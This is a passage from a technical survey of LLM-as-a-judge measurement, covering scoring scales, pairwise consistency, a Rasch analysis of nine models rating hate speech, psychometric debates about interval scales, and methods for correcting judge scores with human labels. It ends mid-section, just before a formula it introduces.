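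The choice of scale can also change the verdict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical scales, then converted the grades to a 0–100 range. Interval measurements would agree after conversion, but 14.2% of the converted grades differed by more than 10 points from the grade on a 0–5 scale. Rounding to whole grades on the 0–5 scale can explain differences of only up to 10 points, though some of the larger ones may be ordinary variation between runs.

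Round numbers seem to matter here too. When the scale ran from 6 to 7, 16% of converted grades were more than 10 points away from the 0–5 result, compared with 82% when it ran from 6.2 to 7.2. A judge whose top grade is 7 on both scales would produce this effect, since 7 converts to 100 on the first and 80 on the second.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that judges agree best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale, so adding more numbers to the scale doesn't by itself bring a judge's scores closer to people's.

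A better remedy is to average the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it before outputting a grade. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. It will most likely report 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally that reporting only the most likely grade discards the rest of the distribution, while the average keeps some of it. In tests by Licht and colleagues, these averages measured texts better than raw grades or direct comparisons. The method requires access to the probabilities, and it helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one grade, as the larger Llama model tended to do.

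### Whether pairwise verdicts form an order

Comparing answers directly avoids bunched scores, but the comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. If a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, its choices don't identify a best answer among the three.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. For each instruction in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user requests, they had a judge compare every pair of answers from three models, in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent in this way on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21–23% whether or not the models were close. Picking each winner by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were barely more consistent than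 chance.

For a competent judge, cycles are uncommon and occur most often where a wrong choice matters least. They also largely disappear when results are averaged. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over the whole benchmark and found no case where model A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The win margins were still inconsistent, so a ranking based on win rates against a single baseline model could change with the choice of baseline.

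One remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. To save money, a new model can instead play opponents chosen by a method like binary search, which takes 5 matches rather than 19 on a leaderboard of 20. The fit produces an order but doesn't remove the contradictions in the judge's choices, just as it doesn't remove those in inconsistent human votes.

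Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, looked at the probabilities behind the verdicts of eight small open-weight judges. They first corrected for a preference for whichever answer comes first. If a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first but only 40% when it comes second, the corrected figure is the average, 60%. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores twice, with the probabilities and with only the direction of each verdict.

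If the probabilities were consistent with Bradley-Terry, the ranking would be the same whether or not the fit used them. On a set of news summaries, discarding the probabilities improved agreement with human rankings for six of the eight judges, though mostly by small amounts. The size of a judge's stated preference was therefore often less reliable than its direction.

Landesberg found a similar problem in 490 pairs. When the judge's internal probabilities gave answer A a 98% chance of being better, on average, A was better 61% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, a 98% probability implies a score gap of 3.9, but the observed frequency supports a gap of only 0.4. Asking the judge to state a probability in words reduced the average error from 27 percentage points to 12.

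Qian and colleagues also report what share of sets of three answers contain a cycle. On ratings of how engaging a chatbot's replies were, the average was 44%. That is higher than a plain count of cycles could give, because each conversation had six replies, and at most 40% of the triples among six items can be cycles. The count probably used probabilities from before the correction for order. In those, a judge that always favours the first answer prefers A to B when A comes first and B to A when B comes first, so the same three answers can count as a cycle in both directions.

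Pooling several judges reduces these inconsistencies. With all eight judges combined, the probabilities became useful again, and the fit that used them had a correlation of 0.49 with human rankings, compared with 0.47 for directions alone. Qian and colleagues raised this to 0.51 by giving each judge k its own noise level tₖ, so that the probability of preferring i to j is

σ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / tₖ).

A score gap of 2 produces an 88% preference from a judge with t = 1 but only 62% from one with t = 4. The fit estimates each judge's noise level, t, from the comparisons, without human labels, and gives less weight to noisier judges. The judges with the most weight had the fewest cycles and tended to agree better with people. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. One that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so this method would give it a high weight.

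## Nine language models rating hate speech on a human scale

Judges differ in severity, or how strict they are, as well as in how noisy their ratings are. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have long corrected for differences in severity between human examiners, often with a family of models named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. In *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), Sachdeva and Boudol applied a Rasch model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech.

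### Comments, questions and raters on one scale

The many-facet Rasch model explains each grade with four numbers. Take a question with ordered answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", numbered so that a higher grade k always means more hateful. The model compares each grade with the one just below it:

log( P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1) ) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

θ is the comment's score, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the threshold for grade k. A question is difficult if a comment has to be very hateful before raters say yes, so "Does this comment call for mass killing?" is more difficult than "Is this comment disrespectful?" A severe rater flags fewer comments because they must be more hateful before that rater says yes, though in everyday language such a rater might be called lenient.

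Suppose a comment has a score of 2, the question has a difficulty of 1, and the threshold between "agree" and "strongly agree" is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 and the odds are even, so when this rater gives one of those two grades, it is "strongly agree" half the time. For a rater one unit more severe, the right-hand side is −1, the odds fall to 0.37 to 1, and the higher grade comes up 27% of the time. Each additional unit of severity divides the odds by 2.7, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting point. If the first rater gave the higher grade 95% of the time, the second would give it 87% of the time.

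If one rater answers the same question about two comments, subtracting one log-odds from the other cancels severity, difficulty and threshold. Only the difference between the two comments' scores remains, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Pairwise votes therefore need no correction for a rater's severity, but they also contain no information about it.

Researchers can estimate raters' severity only if different raters rate some of the same comments. Suppose one group rates one set of comments and another group rates a different set. Adding 1 to the score of every comment in the first set, and to the severity of everyone who rated it, would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Low grades could then come from mild comments or severe raters. Whitfill and Slocum's payments had the same ambiguity.

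### A scale built from 11,143 people's answers

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, planned for this problem when they built the human scale. They started from a theory of the whole range, which ran from supportive speech at −2 through neutral speech at 0, bias, hostility, dehumanisation and violence to genocide at 5. Nine of the ten questions covering this range had five possible answers, and the tenth asked whether the comment was hate speech (yes, no or unclear).

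On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each person got 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set that ran from mild to extreme. The researchers spread each group of new comments over four batches, so that chains of shared comments linked all the raters.

The resulting scores have a reliability of 94%, so about 6% of their variance is measurement error. The true differences between comments are therefore about four times as large as the typical error, which is enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness.

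Kennedy and colleagues expect a severe rater and a lenient one to give different answers about the same comment, and require only that each be consistent. Datasets are more usually judged by how often their annotators agree. But the method can't detect a bias that all the raters share, so a comment that everyone misreads in the same way will get a reliable but wrong score.

Kennedy and colleagues compare their scale with temperature, where differences between values are meaningful. The zero on their scale is also a convention, since adding 1 to every comment's score and every question's difficulty changes no probability. But the questions can give meaning to particular points on the scale. If the question about violence is yes-or-no, a rater of severity 0 has a 50% chance of saying that a comment calls for violence when the comment's score equals the question's difficulty. A platform that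 removed comments above that point could explain what its cut-off meant, which it couldn't do with a cut-off of 2 on a reward model's scores.

The researchers also trained an evaluator on the scale. Their network takes a comment and a rater's severity as input and predicts the answers to the ten questions, which a formula converts into a score. These scores correlated at 0.843 with the ones based on human answers, compared with 0.839 for a network that predicted the score directly and 0.655 for the toxicity ratings of Jigsaw's existing classifier. Predicting the answers first added almost no accuracy, but it lets a user see which answers produced a score.

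### The same order with different spacing

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the ten questions to nine language models and fitted scales in three ways. The first used only the human answers, and the second used only the models' answers for 5,990 of the comments. For the third, they fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human answers, and estimated only the models' severities and grade thresholds.

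The comments fall in almost the same order on the human scale and the models' own scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. A high correlation was easier to reach because Kennedy and colleagues had oversampled comments that were likely to be supportive or very hateful, and extremes are easier to put in order than comments in the middle.

The positions of the questions, however, differed between the models' scale and the human one. Sachdeva and Boudol shifted the human scale until the question about sentiment had the same position on both. The questions about respect, attack and insult were then spaced similarly, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, so a comment had to be more extreme before the models answered yes to them. Two questions also swapped places in the order. Models called a comment hate speech more readily than people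 did, and called it dehumanising less readily.

More consistent raters produce larger gaps on this kind of scale, and the models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions. But greater consistency would stretch the whole scale, not mainly the top, so it can't explain the difference in shape.

Two comments illustrate the difference. One told an immigrant, in profane terms, to learn the local language. About 65% of the human raters called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models (22%) did. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both groups said it called for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models said it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that models read the most severe questions more literally than people do. They also suspect that safety training leads models to apply the general label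 "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group.

### Agreement on grades that are out of order

The thresholds τₖ show whether raters use the grades in order. "Strongly agree" should have a higher threshold than "agree". If it doesn't, "agree" is never the most likely answer for any comment. The table shows an invented question with three grades, for a comment exactly in the middle of the question's range.

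| Thresholds | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order (−1, then 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Out of order (1, then −1) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the second row, raters jump from one end of the scale to the other, so the question works more like a yes-or-no question and the middle grade adds little information.

The language models' thresholds were in order for the questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. The questions about insult and inferior status each had one step out of order, and those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide showed no overall order. Yet the models agreed well about violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who all use only the two ends of a scale can agree closely, so high agreement doesn't show that the five grades are five different levels.

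People had similar trouble, although Sachdeva and Boudol list this among the ways that models differ from people. The human scale merges grades, leaving only two each for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. People's ratings even needed merged grades for humiliation and attack, where the models used all five in order. The problem seems to lie partly in the questions. "Somewhat" calling for the killing of a large group has no clear meaning, so both people and models might reasonably avoid the middle grades.

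Agreement among the models is also a poor guide to whether they agree with people. When the models were asked whether a comment is hate speech, their agreement with one another was 0.861, among the highest of the ten questions, but their average agreement with the median human answer was 0.700, the lowest of the ten.

### A lower bar on average

On the scale anchored to human values, all nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they flagged comments more readily. These estimates come from 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. The last column below converts each severity into the probability that the model picks the higher of two adjacent grades when a rater of severity 0 would pick it half the time. The capability index is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

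| Language model | Severity | Capability index | Chance of higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 47.9 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 57.2 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 41.9 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 46.8 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 46.5 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 51.5 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 38.6 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 33.3 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 14.5 | 78% |

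Llama's odds of picking the higher grade are three times GPT-5.4's. A platform that replaced one model with the other would therefore flag a different number of comments, even under the same rules.

Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to rate more severely, which brought them closer to people (correlation 0.52). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest this could come from changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models, or better judgment. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. Many of the 33 models are successive versions from the same few companies, so they are not independent.

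A model's average severity hides differences between questions. When the researchers let severity vary by question, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from the model's average. About nine would do so by chance at the loosest significance level they mark. All nine models called comments hate speech more readily than their average severity would suggest, and most were less ready to identify dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A platform that removes whatever its raters call hate speech would therefore remove more comments with these models than with human raters, but it might send fewer alerts if it reported calls for mass killing to the police.

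### Question order and target groups

Most models also became more severe when the prompt put the severe questions first, starting with genocide, instead of last. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. Reversing the order divided the odds of a higher grade by 1.31 for MiniMax and by 1.84 for GPT-OSS. A grade that GPT-OSS had given half the time would be given 35% of the time after the reversal. The reversed prompt also left out an example that explained what "dehumanizes" meant, so part of the shift may come from the wording.

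Asking each question in a separate prompt changed most models' severities by less than 0.2, but MiniMax's fell by 0.63, more than half the difference between GPT-5.4 and Llama. A severity estimate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a developer who rewrites the prompt has to estimate it again.

Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated a separate adjustment for each model on each of 14 target groups, to see whether the bar depends on whom a comment targets. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were significant. Every model had a lower bar for comments about Muslims, and most had a lower bar for comments about Jewish people, so they flagged these comments more readily than the models' average severity predicts. The bar was generally higher for comments about gay people. The more capable models generally had a higher bar for comments about Black people, and the less capable ones had a lower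 bar.

These adjustments measure how the models differ from human raters, because the comments' scores on this scale come from people. If human raters overlook some hostility towards Muslims, a model that detects it will seem too quick to flag. The figures show that models and people treat the groups differently, but not whether the models or the people are biased.

### Why Rasch analysts claim equal intervals

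Rasch analysts base their claim to interval measurement on a property called invariance. If the Rasch equation holds, a comment that scores 1 above another has 2.7 times the odds of the higher grade, regardless of the rater or the question. A gap of 1 then has the same meaning everywhere on the scale.

*Scientific Measurement*, an essay by a supporter of Rasch analysis, contrasts the method with adding up grades, which just assumes that the total depends on the quality of interest. A Rasch analysis tests whether the answers fit that assumption. When they don't, analysts in this tradition blame the questions, the raters or the definition of the quality rather than change the equation. Kennedy and colleagues accordingly removed raters whose answers fit the model poorly.

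By this standard, people and language models don't share one hate-speech scale. The distance between two questions depends on who is answering, which violates invariance. Subtracting a model's average severity would make its ratings match human ones on average, but the model would still flag too many comments as hate speech and too few as calls for genocide. A developer would need a separate correction for each question, and perhaps for each target group.

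### Michell's objection

Some critics think a good fit wouldn't establish equal intervals either. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, argues that psychometricians assume attitudes and abilities are quantities, when they may have only an order. The Rasch model assumes that what it measures is a quantity, and Michell gives two reasons why a good fit doesn't confirm that assumption.

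Data from a source that is only ordinal can still fit a strict measurement model. Michell wrote attitude statements whose meanings put them in order but set no distances between them, and people's responses fitted such a model almost perfectly. Other researchers have fitted the Rasch model to tasks based on Piaget's stages of child development, which are also only ordered. Analysts make a fit even more likely by dropping the questions that don't fit.

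The other reason is that the spacing comes from the assumed noise. Without noise, a rater who says yes to a question reveals only that the comment is above the rater's threshold for that question, which is ordinal information. The analyst gets distances only by assuming that errors follow a logistic curve. Michell objects that psychometricians get their measurements from the part of the model they understand least, the distribution of errors.

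The spacing of Bradley-Terry scores depends on the same assumption, and there the choice of curve mattered most for nearly unanimous votes. In the hate-speech study, it should matter most for the questions that few comments satisfy. Suppose one rater says yes to the genocide question for about 5% of comments and another for about 1%. The gap between them is 1.7 times the gap between a rater at 50% and one at 73% if the noise is logistic, but 1.1 times if it is normal. The distances between the severe questions on the models' scale are therefore less certain than the finding that two questions changed places.

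Michell does think the hypothesis is testable. The theory of conjoint measurement sets out cancellation conditions, which additive scores must meet whatever the shape of the noise. The table below gives invented figures for how often three raters flag three comments.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Comment B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Comment C | 60% | 70% | 90% |

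All three raters rank the comments in the same order by how often they flag them, and the raters' own flagging rates fall in the same order on every comment. If the comments have scores a, b and c, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ measure how readily each rater flags, then a + r₂ > b + r₁, because rater 2 flags A more often than rater 1 flags B. Similarly, b + r₃ > c + r₂, because rater 3 flags B more often than rater 2 flags C. Adding the inequalities and cancelling common terms gives a + r₃ > c + r₁, so rater 3 should flag A more often than rater 1 flags C. But rater 3 flags A 40% of the time, and rater 1 flags C 60% of the time. No scores for the comments and raters can therefore produce this table by addition, even though the order is perfectly consistent.

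Michell was replying to Borsboom and Mellenbergh's *Why psychometrics is not pathological* (2004), which points out that at least one class of these models can be stated in terms of conjoint measurement. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept that nobody can test directly whether an attribute is a quantity, but say that every test of fit tests that assumption along with the others. Michell answers that this would count only if psychometricians were willing to give up the assumption when a model failed, and that in the textbooks Michell examined, they always blamed something else. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a response from within the Rasch community, accepts that cancellation tests are still relevant but adds that some misfit has to be tolerated.

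Michell seems right that model fit alone is weak evidence for equal intervals. This objection is less of a problem for the findings about severity, because if one rater flags the same comments more often than another on every question, their thresholds differ whether or not hatefulness is a quantity.

### Averaging ratings anyway

Most researchers average the grades instead of fitting a Rasch model. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three leading psychology journals for articles that used Likert ratings, which are graded answers from "disagree" to "agree". Every article that analysed ordinal ratings treated them as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist, miss ones that do, and even put two groups in the wrong order. Averaging the answers to several questions doesn't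 solve the problem.

An invented example shows how the order can reverse. Raters grade the answers of two AI systems from 1 to 5. System A gets a 5 on 57% of its answers and a 1 on 12%. System B gets a 5 on half of its answers and almost never gets less than a 3. A averages 3.93 and B averages 4.32, so B seems better.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model instead. It uses cut-points, as Afsharrad and colleagues did for preference grades, and assumes that the quality behind the grades follows a normal distribution. If the cut-points are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 reproduce A's grades, while a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1 reproduce B's. A now seems better than B, because the average grade did not reflect how far A's best answers exceeded the cut-point for a 5.

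But this ranking depends on the normal distribution, as Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, point out. The raters' grades would be the same if the true value of an answer were any increasing function of the quality h in the model, such as −e^(−ch), which makes each further unit of quality worth less than the one before. Under that function, the two averages are equal when

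c = 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_A² − σ_B²) = 2 × 0.5 / (9 − 1) = 0.125,

where μ is each system's mean and σ its standard deviation. B is ahead at any higher value of c. At 0.125, each unit is worth about 12% less than the one before, so a fairly mild curve is enough to reverse the ranking again. Bond and Lang show that some curve of this family always reverses the order of two means unless the standard deviations are exactly equal.

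They applied the argument to nine prominent findings about happiness and could reverse the standard results in each area. One is the Easterlin paradox, that average happiness in the United States has not risen with national income. In their empirical appendix, the relationship turns positive at c = 0.68 but is not statistically significant at the 5% level until c = 2.25. So reversing a sign can take much less curvature than establishing the opposite conclusion.

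Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the answer options in the same way, and rejected that hypothesis wherever the data allowed a test. When men report more happiness than women on a three-point scale, men may be happier or may just have a lower threshold for saying so. This is again the problem of severity. It is easier to solve in AI evaluation than in happiness surveys, because two raters can grade the same comment or answer, whereas each survey respondent rates only their own life.

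Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend numerical ratings of feelings by showing what they predict. Using surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades, they tested whether satisfaction in one year predicted leaving a home, partner or job, or going into hospital, by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts did. Many margins were small. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the facts explained 8.9%. The chance of leaving also fell in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rose, and Kaiser and Oswald infer that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for their feelings.

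Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, reject that inference. The number of Beach Boys records a person has bought would predict arthritis, because older people have bought more of them, but it doesn't measure health. The nearly straight line is also weaker evidence of equal spacing than it looks. The line would also be straight if the last small drop in satisfaction made people much more likely to quit and they changed their rating a lot in response to it, because the two curves would cancel. Kaiser and Oswald do show that the ratings contain a lot of information, which answers the critics who consider them arbitrary.

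*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close ratings come to equal intervals, since "ordinal or cardinal" is too narrow a choice. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* tests this by comparing people's direct ratings with a second scale built indirectly from their judgments. Among participants whose second scale passed a test for equal intervals, only 44% had direct ratings of pleasure that also passed, and only 23% had direct ratings of disgust that did. The two scales still had an average correlation of about 0.8 for both emotions, but individuals varied widely, from 0.18 to 0.96 for disgust. A particular rater can therefore be far from an interval scale even when the average rater is close to one.

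New experiments in Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggest that people's use of rating scales is only mildly non-linear. The 2025 version of the paper re-estimated more than 30,000 published results on wellbeing and found that mild distortions rarely changed the direction of an effect, but made its statistical significance and its size relative to other effects unreliable. According to their table of individual findings, no relabelling of the scale can reverse the drop in life satisfaction in the first year of widowhood or unemployment, though the smaller effects five to six years later can be reversed.

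A developer can run the same check on two AI systems by working out how unequal the steps between grades would have to be to change which system leads. Systems A and B fail because a curve of 12% per unit would reverse their order, and that is well within what a rater might plausibly have in mind.

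## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

A developer may only need a judge's scores to match the ones people would have given, whether or not human grades have equal steps. People grade a small sample of the answers that the judge has graded, and the developer uses the two sets of grades to convert the rest of the judge's scores. The converted scores take on the properties of the human scale, so they have a pass mark if the people applied one and are only ordinal if the people's grades were.

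### The same preference, with a gap 2.8 times as large

Even a judge that ranks well may need this conversion. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied decompiled code, which is source code that software reconstructs from a compiled program. Because this code is hard to read, Asjad had a language model rewrite it with clearer names and comments. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated both versions from 1 to 5 without being told which was which, and a human volunteer rated 20 of the same pairs.

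| Overall usefulness | Original | Rewritten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge and the human raters both preferred the rewritten code in at least 18 of the 20 pairs, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the humans', mostly because it rated the original code much lower than they did.

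The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. If two raters both put all 20 rewritten versions above all 20 originals but ordered the items within each group at random, their rank correlation would still average 0.75.

The size of the discrepancy is also uncertain. The volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering, and when they rated four pairs again, their ratings moved by 0.94 points on average. The judge's gap was larger on all four rating questions, but 2.8 was the highest ratio, and the ratio for the usefulness of comments was only 1.1. Nobody has validated either set of ratings, so it may be the volunteer who misjudged the original code.

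A developer who accepts the volunteer's ratings as the standard could convert the judge's with a straight line:

human rating = 3.00 + 0.36 × (judge's rating − 1.30).

This shrinks the gap from 3.45 to 1.25 and leaves the order unchanged. But a straight line fits any two averages, so the developer would need human labels on code of other quality levels to check the conversion between those two points.

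### From a judge's pass rate to the human one

With pass/fail verdicts, the developer needs to know how often the judge accepts good answers and how often it rejects bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect screening tests. Let θ be the share of answers that people would pass, a the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate p combines the good answers it accepts and the bad ones it fails to reject:

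p = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 60% of all answers, including 90% of the good ones, and rejects 70% of the bad ones. The true pass rate is then (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, for a total of 60.

This judge's pass rate can only range from 30%, when every answer is bad, to 90%, when every answer is good. It is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. A true difference of 10 points between two models shows up as 6. The correction restores both the pass rate and the difference, but it applies only to the total, so it doesn't show which 15 of the 60 accepted answers are bad.

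The effect of the correction depends on the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. The model correctly identified 87.1% of similar pairs (a) and 96.8% of dissimilar pairs (b). With these values, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

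### How wide the interval is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the developer has to estimate p, a and b from samples. If the judge grades n answers, and people have labelled m₁ good and m₀ bad ones to measure its errors, the standard error is approximately

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ²·a(1 − a)/m₁ ) / (a + b − 1).

In the example, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the standard error is 5.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment for limited samples, which hardly changes the interval here. Having the judge grade a million answers would only narrow the interval from about ±10 points to ±9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

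The developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of 200 randomly chosen answers that people passed, which would give a narrower interval of ±7 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be more than about 85% accurate to be worth using, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

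### Error rates that belong to another model

The labelled set doesn't need the same share of good answers as the target set, because the developer measures a and b separately. But the judge must make errors at the same rates in both sets.

Suppose a developer measures the judge's errors on an old model and then uses them to correct its scores for both that model and a new one. People would pass half the answers from each. The judge rejects 70% of the old model's bad answers but only 50% of the new model's, which are more convincing. It therefore passes 60% of the old model's answers and 70% of the new model's, a false gain of 10 points. The correction changes these rates to 50% and 67%, so the false gain grows to 17 points. Dividing by a + b − 1 restores real differences that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges differences caused by a change in the judge's error rates.

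*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on 20 pairs of successive versions of a coding agent, using software tests to check whether each fix worked. Estimates of the difference between versions from three judges' raw verdicts were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the verdicts with the judges' error rates on the older version raised the average error to 19.5 points. Two of the judges typically accepted about two thirds of the failed fixes and nearly nine tenths of the working ones, so a + b − 1 was between 0.2 and 0.25, and the correction multiplied any mismatch by four or five. All three judges were also more likely to accept failed fixes from more capable agents, so error rates measured before an upgrade are likely to be wrong after it.

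The correction can strengthen a wrong conclusion. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single labelled set put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

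Correction can also fail when the judge flags no defects. The formula then gives zero or a negative number, however many defects human reviewers find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of an AI agent's conversations in which the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Matching grades by quantile

The same approach works for grades if the developer estimates, for each grade an answer can deserve, how often the judge gives each of the other grades. With five grades, that means estimating 20 rates instead of two. This corrects the count of answers that deserve each grade but doesn't regrade individual answers.

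Quantile matching replaces each of the judge's grades with the grade at the same position in the human distribution. If the judge and a group of people have graded the same 100 answers, for example, the answer with the judge's tenth-highest grade receives the tenth-highest human grade.

| Grade | Judge's share | Judge, running total | People's share | People, running total | Judge's grade becomes |
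|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| 4 | 30% | 60% | 25% | 85% | 3 |
| 5 | 40% | 100% | 15% | 100% | 5 |

To convert a 4, first find the share of the judge's grades that are 4 or lower, which is 60%. Then find the lowest human grade whose running total reaches 60%, which is 3. In symbols, if F_J and F_H are the running totals for the judge and the people, a judge's grade j becomes

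g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

This conversion never reverses the order of two answers, though it can create ties, as it does here with the judge's 1s and 2s. It can't separate answers the judge has tied. The judge gave 40 answers a 5, so all 40 get a 5 on the new scale, although people gave a 5 to only 15 answers.

Relabelling the judge's grades in any way that preserves their order would leave the running totals and the converted grades the same. The method therefore ignores the spacing of the judge's grades and takes all its spacing from the people's grades. The step from 4 to 5 on the judge's scale becomes a step from 3 to 5 because of how many answers received each grade, not because anyone judged the improvement to be twice as large. With a stricter group whose running totals were 30%, 60%, 85%, 95% and 100%, the judge's 4 would become a 2 instead of a 3.

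The conversion also doesn't account for which answers got which grades. A judge that ranked every answer backwards could still have the same distribution of grades as the human graders, and the method would then leave its grades unchanged.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (*Quantiles, Not Points*, 2026) tested a streaming version, which updates the running totals after each new human label. They compared 17 methods using five datasets with five-point scales and four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and evaluated them on the 30% of the data they had set aside. The table gives median results. The raw figures are derived from the improvements the paper reports. The distance is the average number of grades by which one distribution would have to shift to match the other.

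| Method | Average error, in grades | Distance between distributions | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Average of the nearest labelled examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Best-fitting non-decreasing curve | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching ranked first overall, but its clearest lead was on the distance between distributions, the measure it minimises. On the other two measures, it was about as good as simpler methods. Using the judge's probabilities for each grade instead of its single grade reduced the distance only slightly, to 0.24.

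The median rank correlation with human grades was 0.49 both before and after calibration. Calibration brought the judges' grades closer to human grades in level and spread, but it didn't make them better at predicting which answers people preferred. A developer who uses a judge for best-of-N would therefore gain nothing from this kind of calibration.

The method doesn't need many labels. Stopping after 200 gave errors only 5–6% higher than those at the best point in each run. But all the methods did poorly on BiGGen Bench, where the grading criteria change from task to task, so a single conversion probably can't work for tasks that people grade by different standards.

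A developer must also keep the conversion fixed when new answers arrive. If the developer recomputed the judge's running totals on each new batch but kept the old human totals, every batch would get roughly the same spread of grades, and the grades would not show any improvement in the answers.

### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

If the aim is to estimate an average, there is a method that makes no assumption about the judge's errors. Prediction-powered estimation starts with the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a labelled sample:

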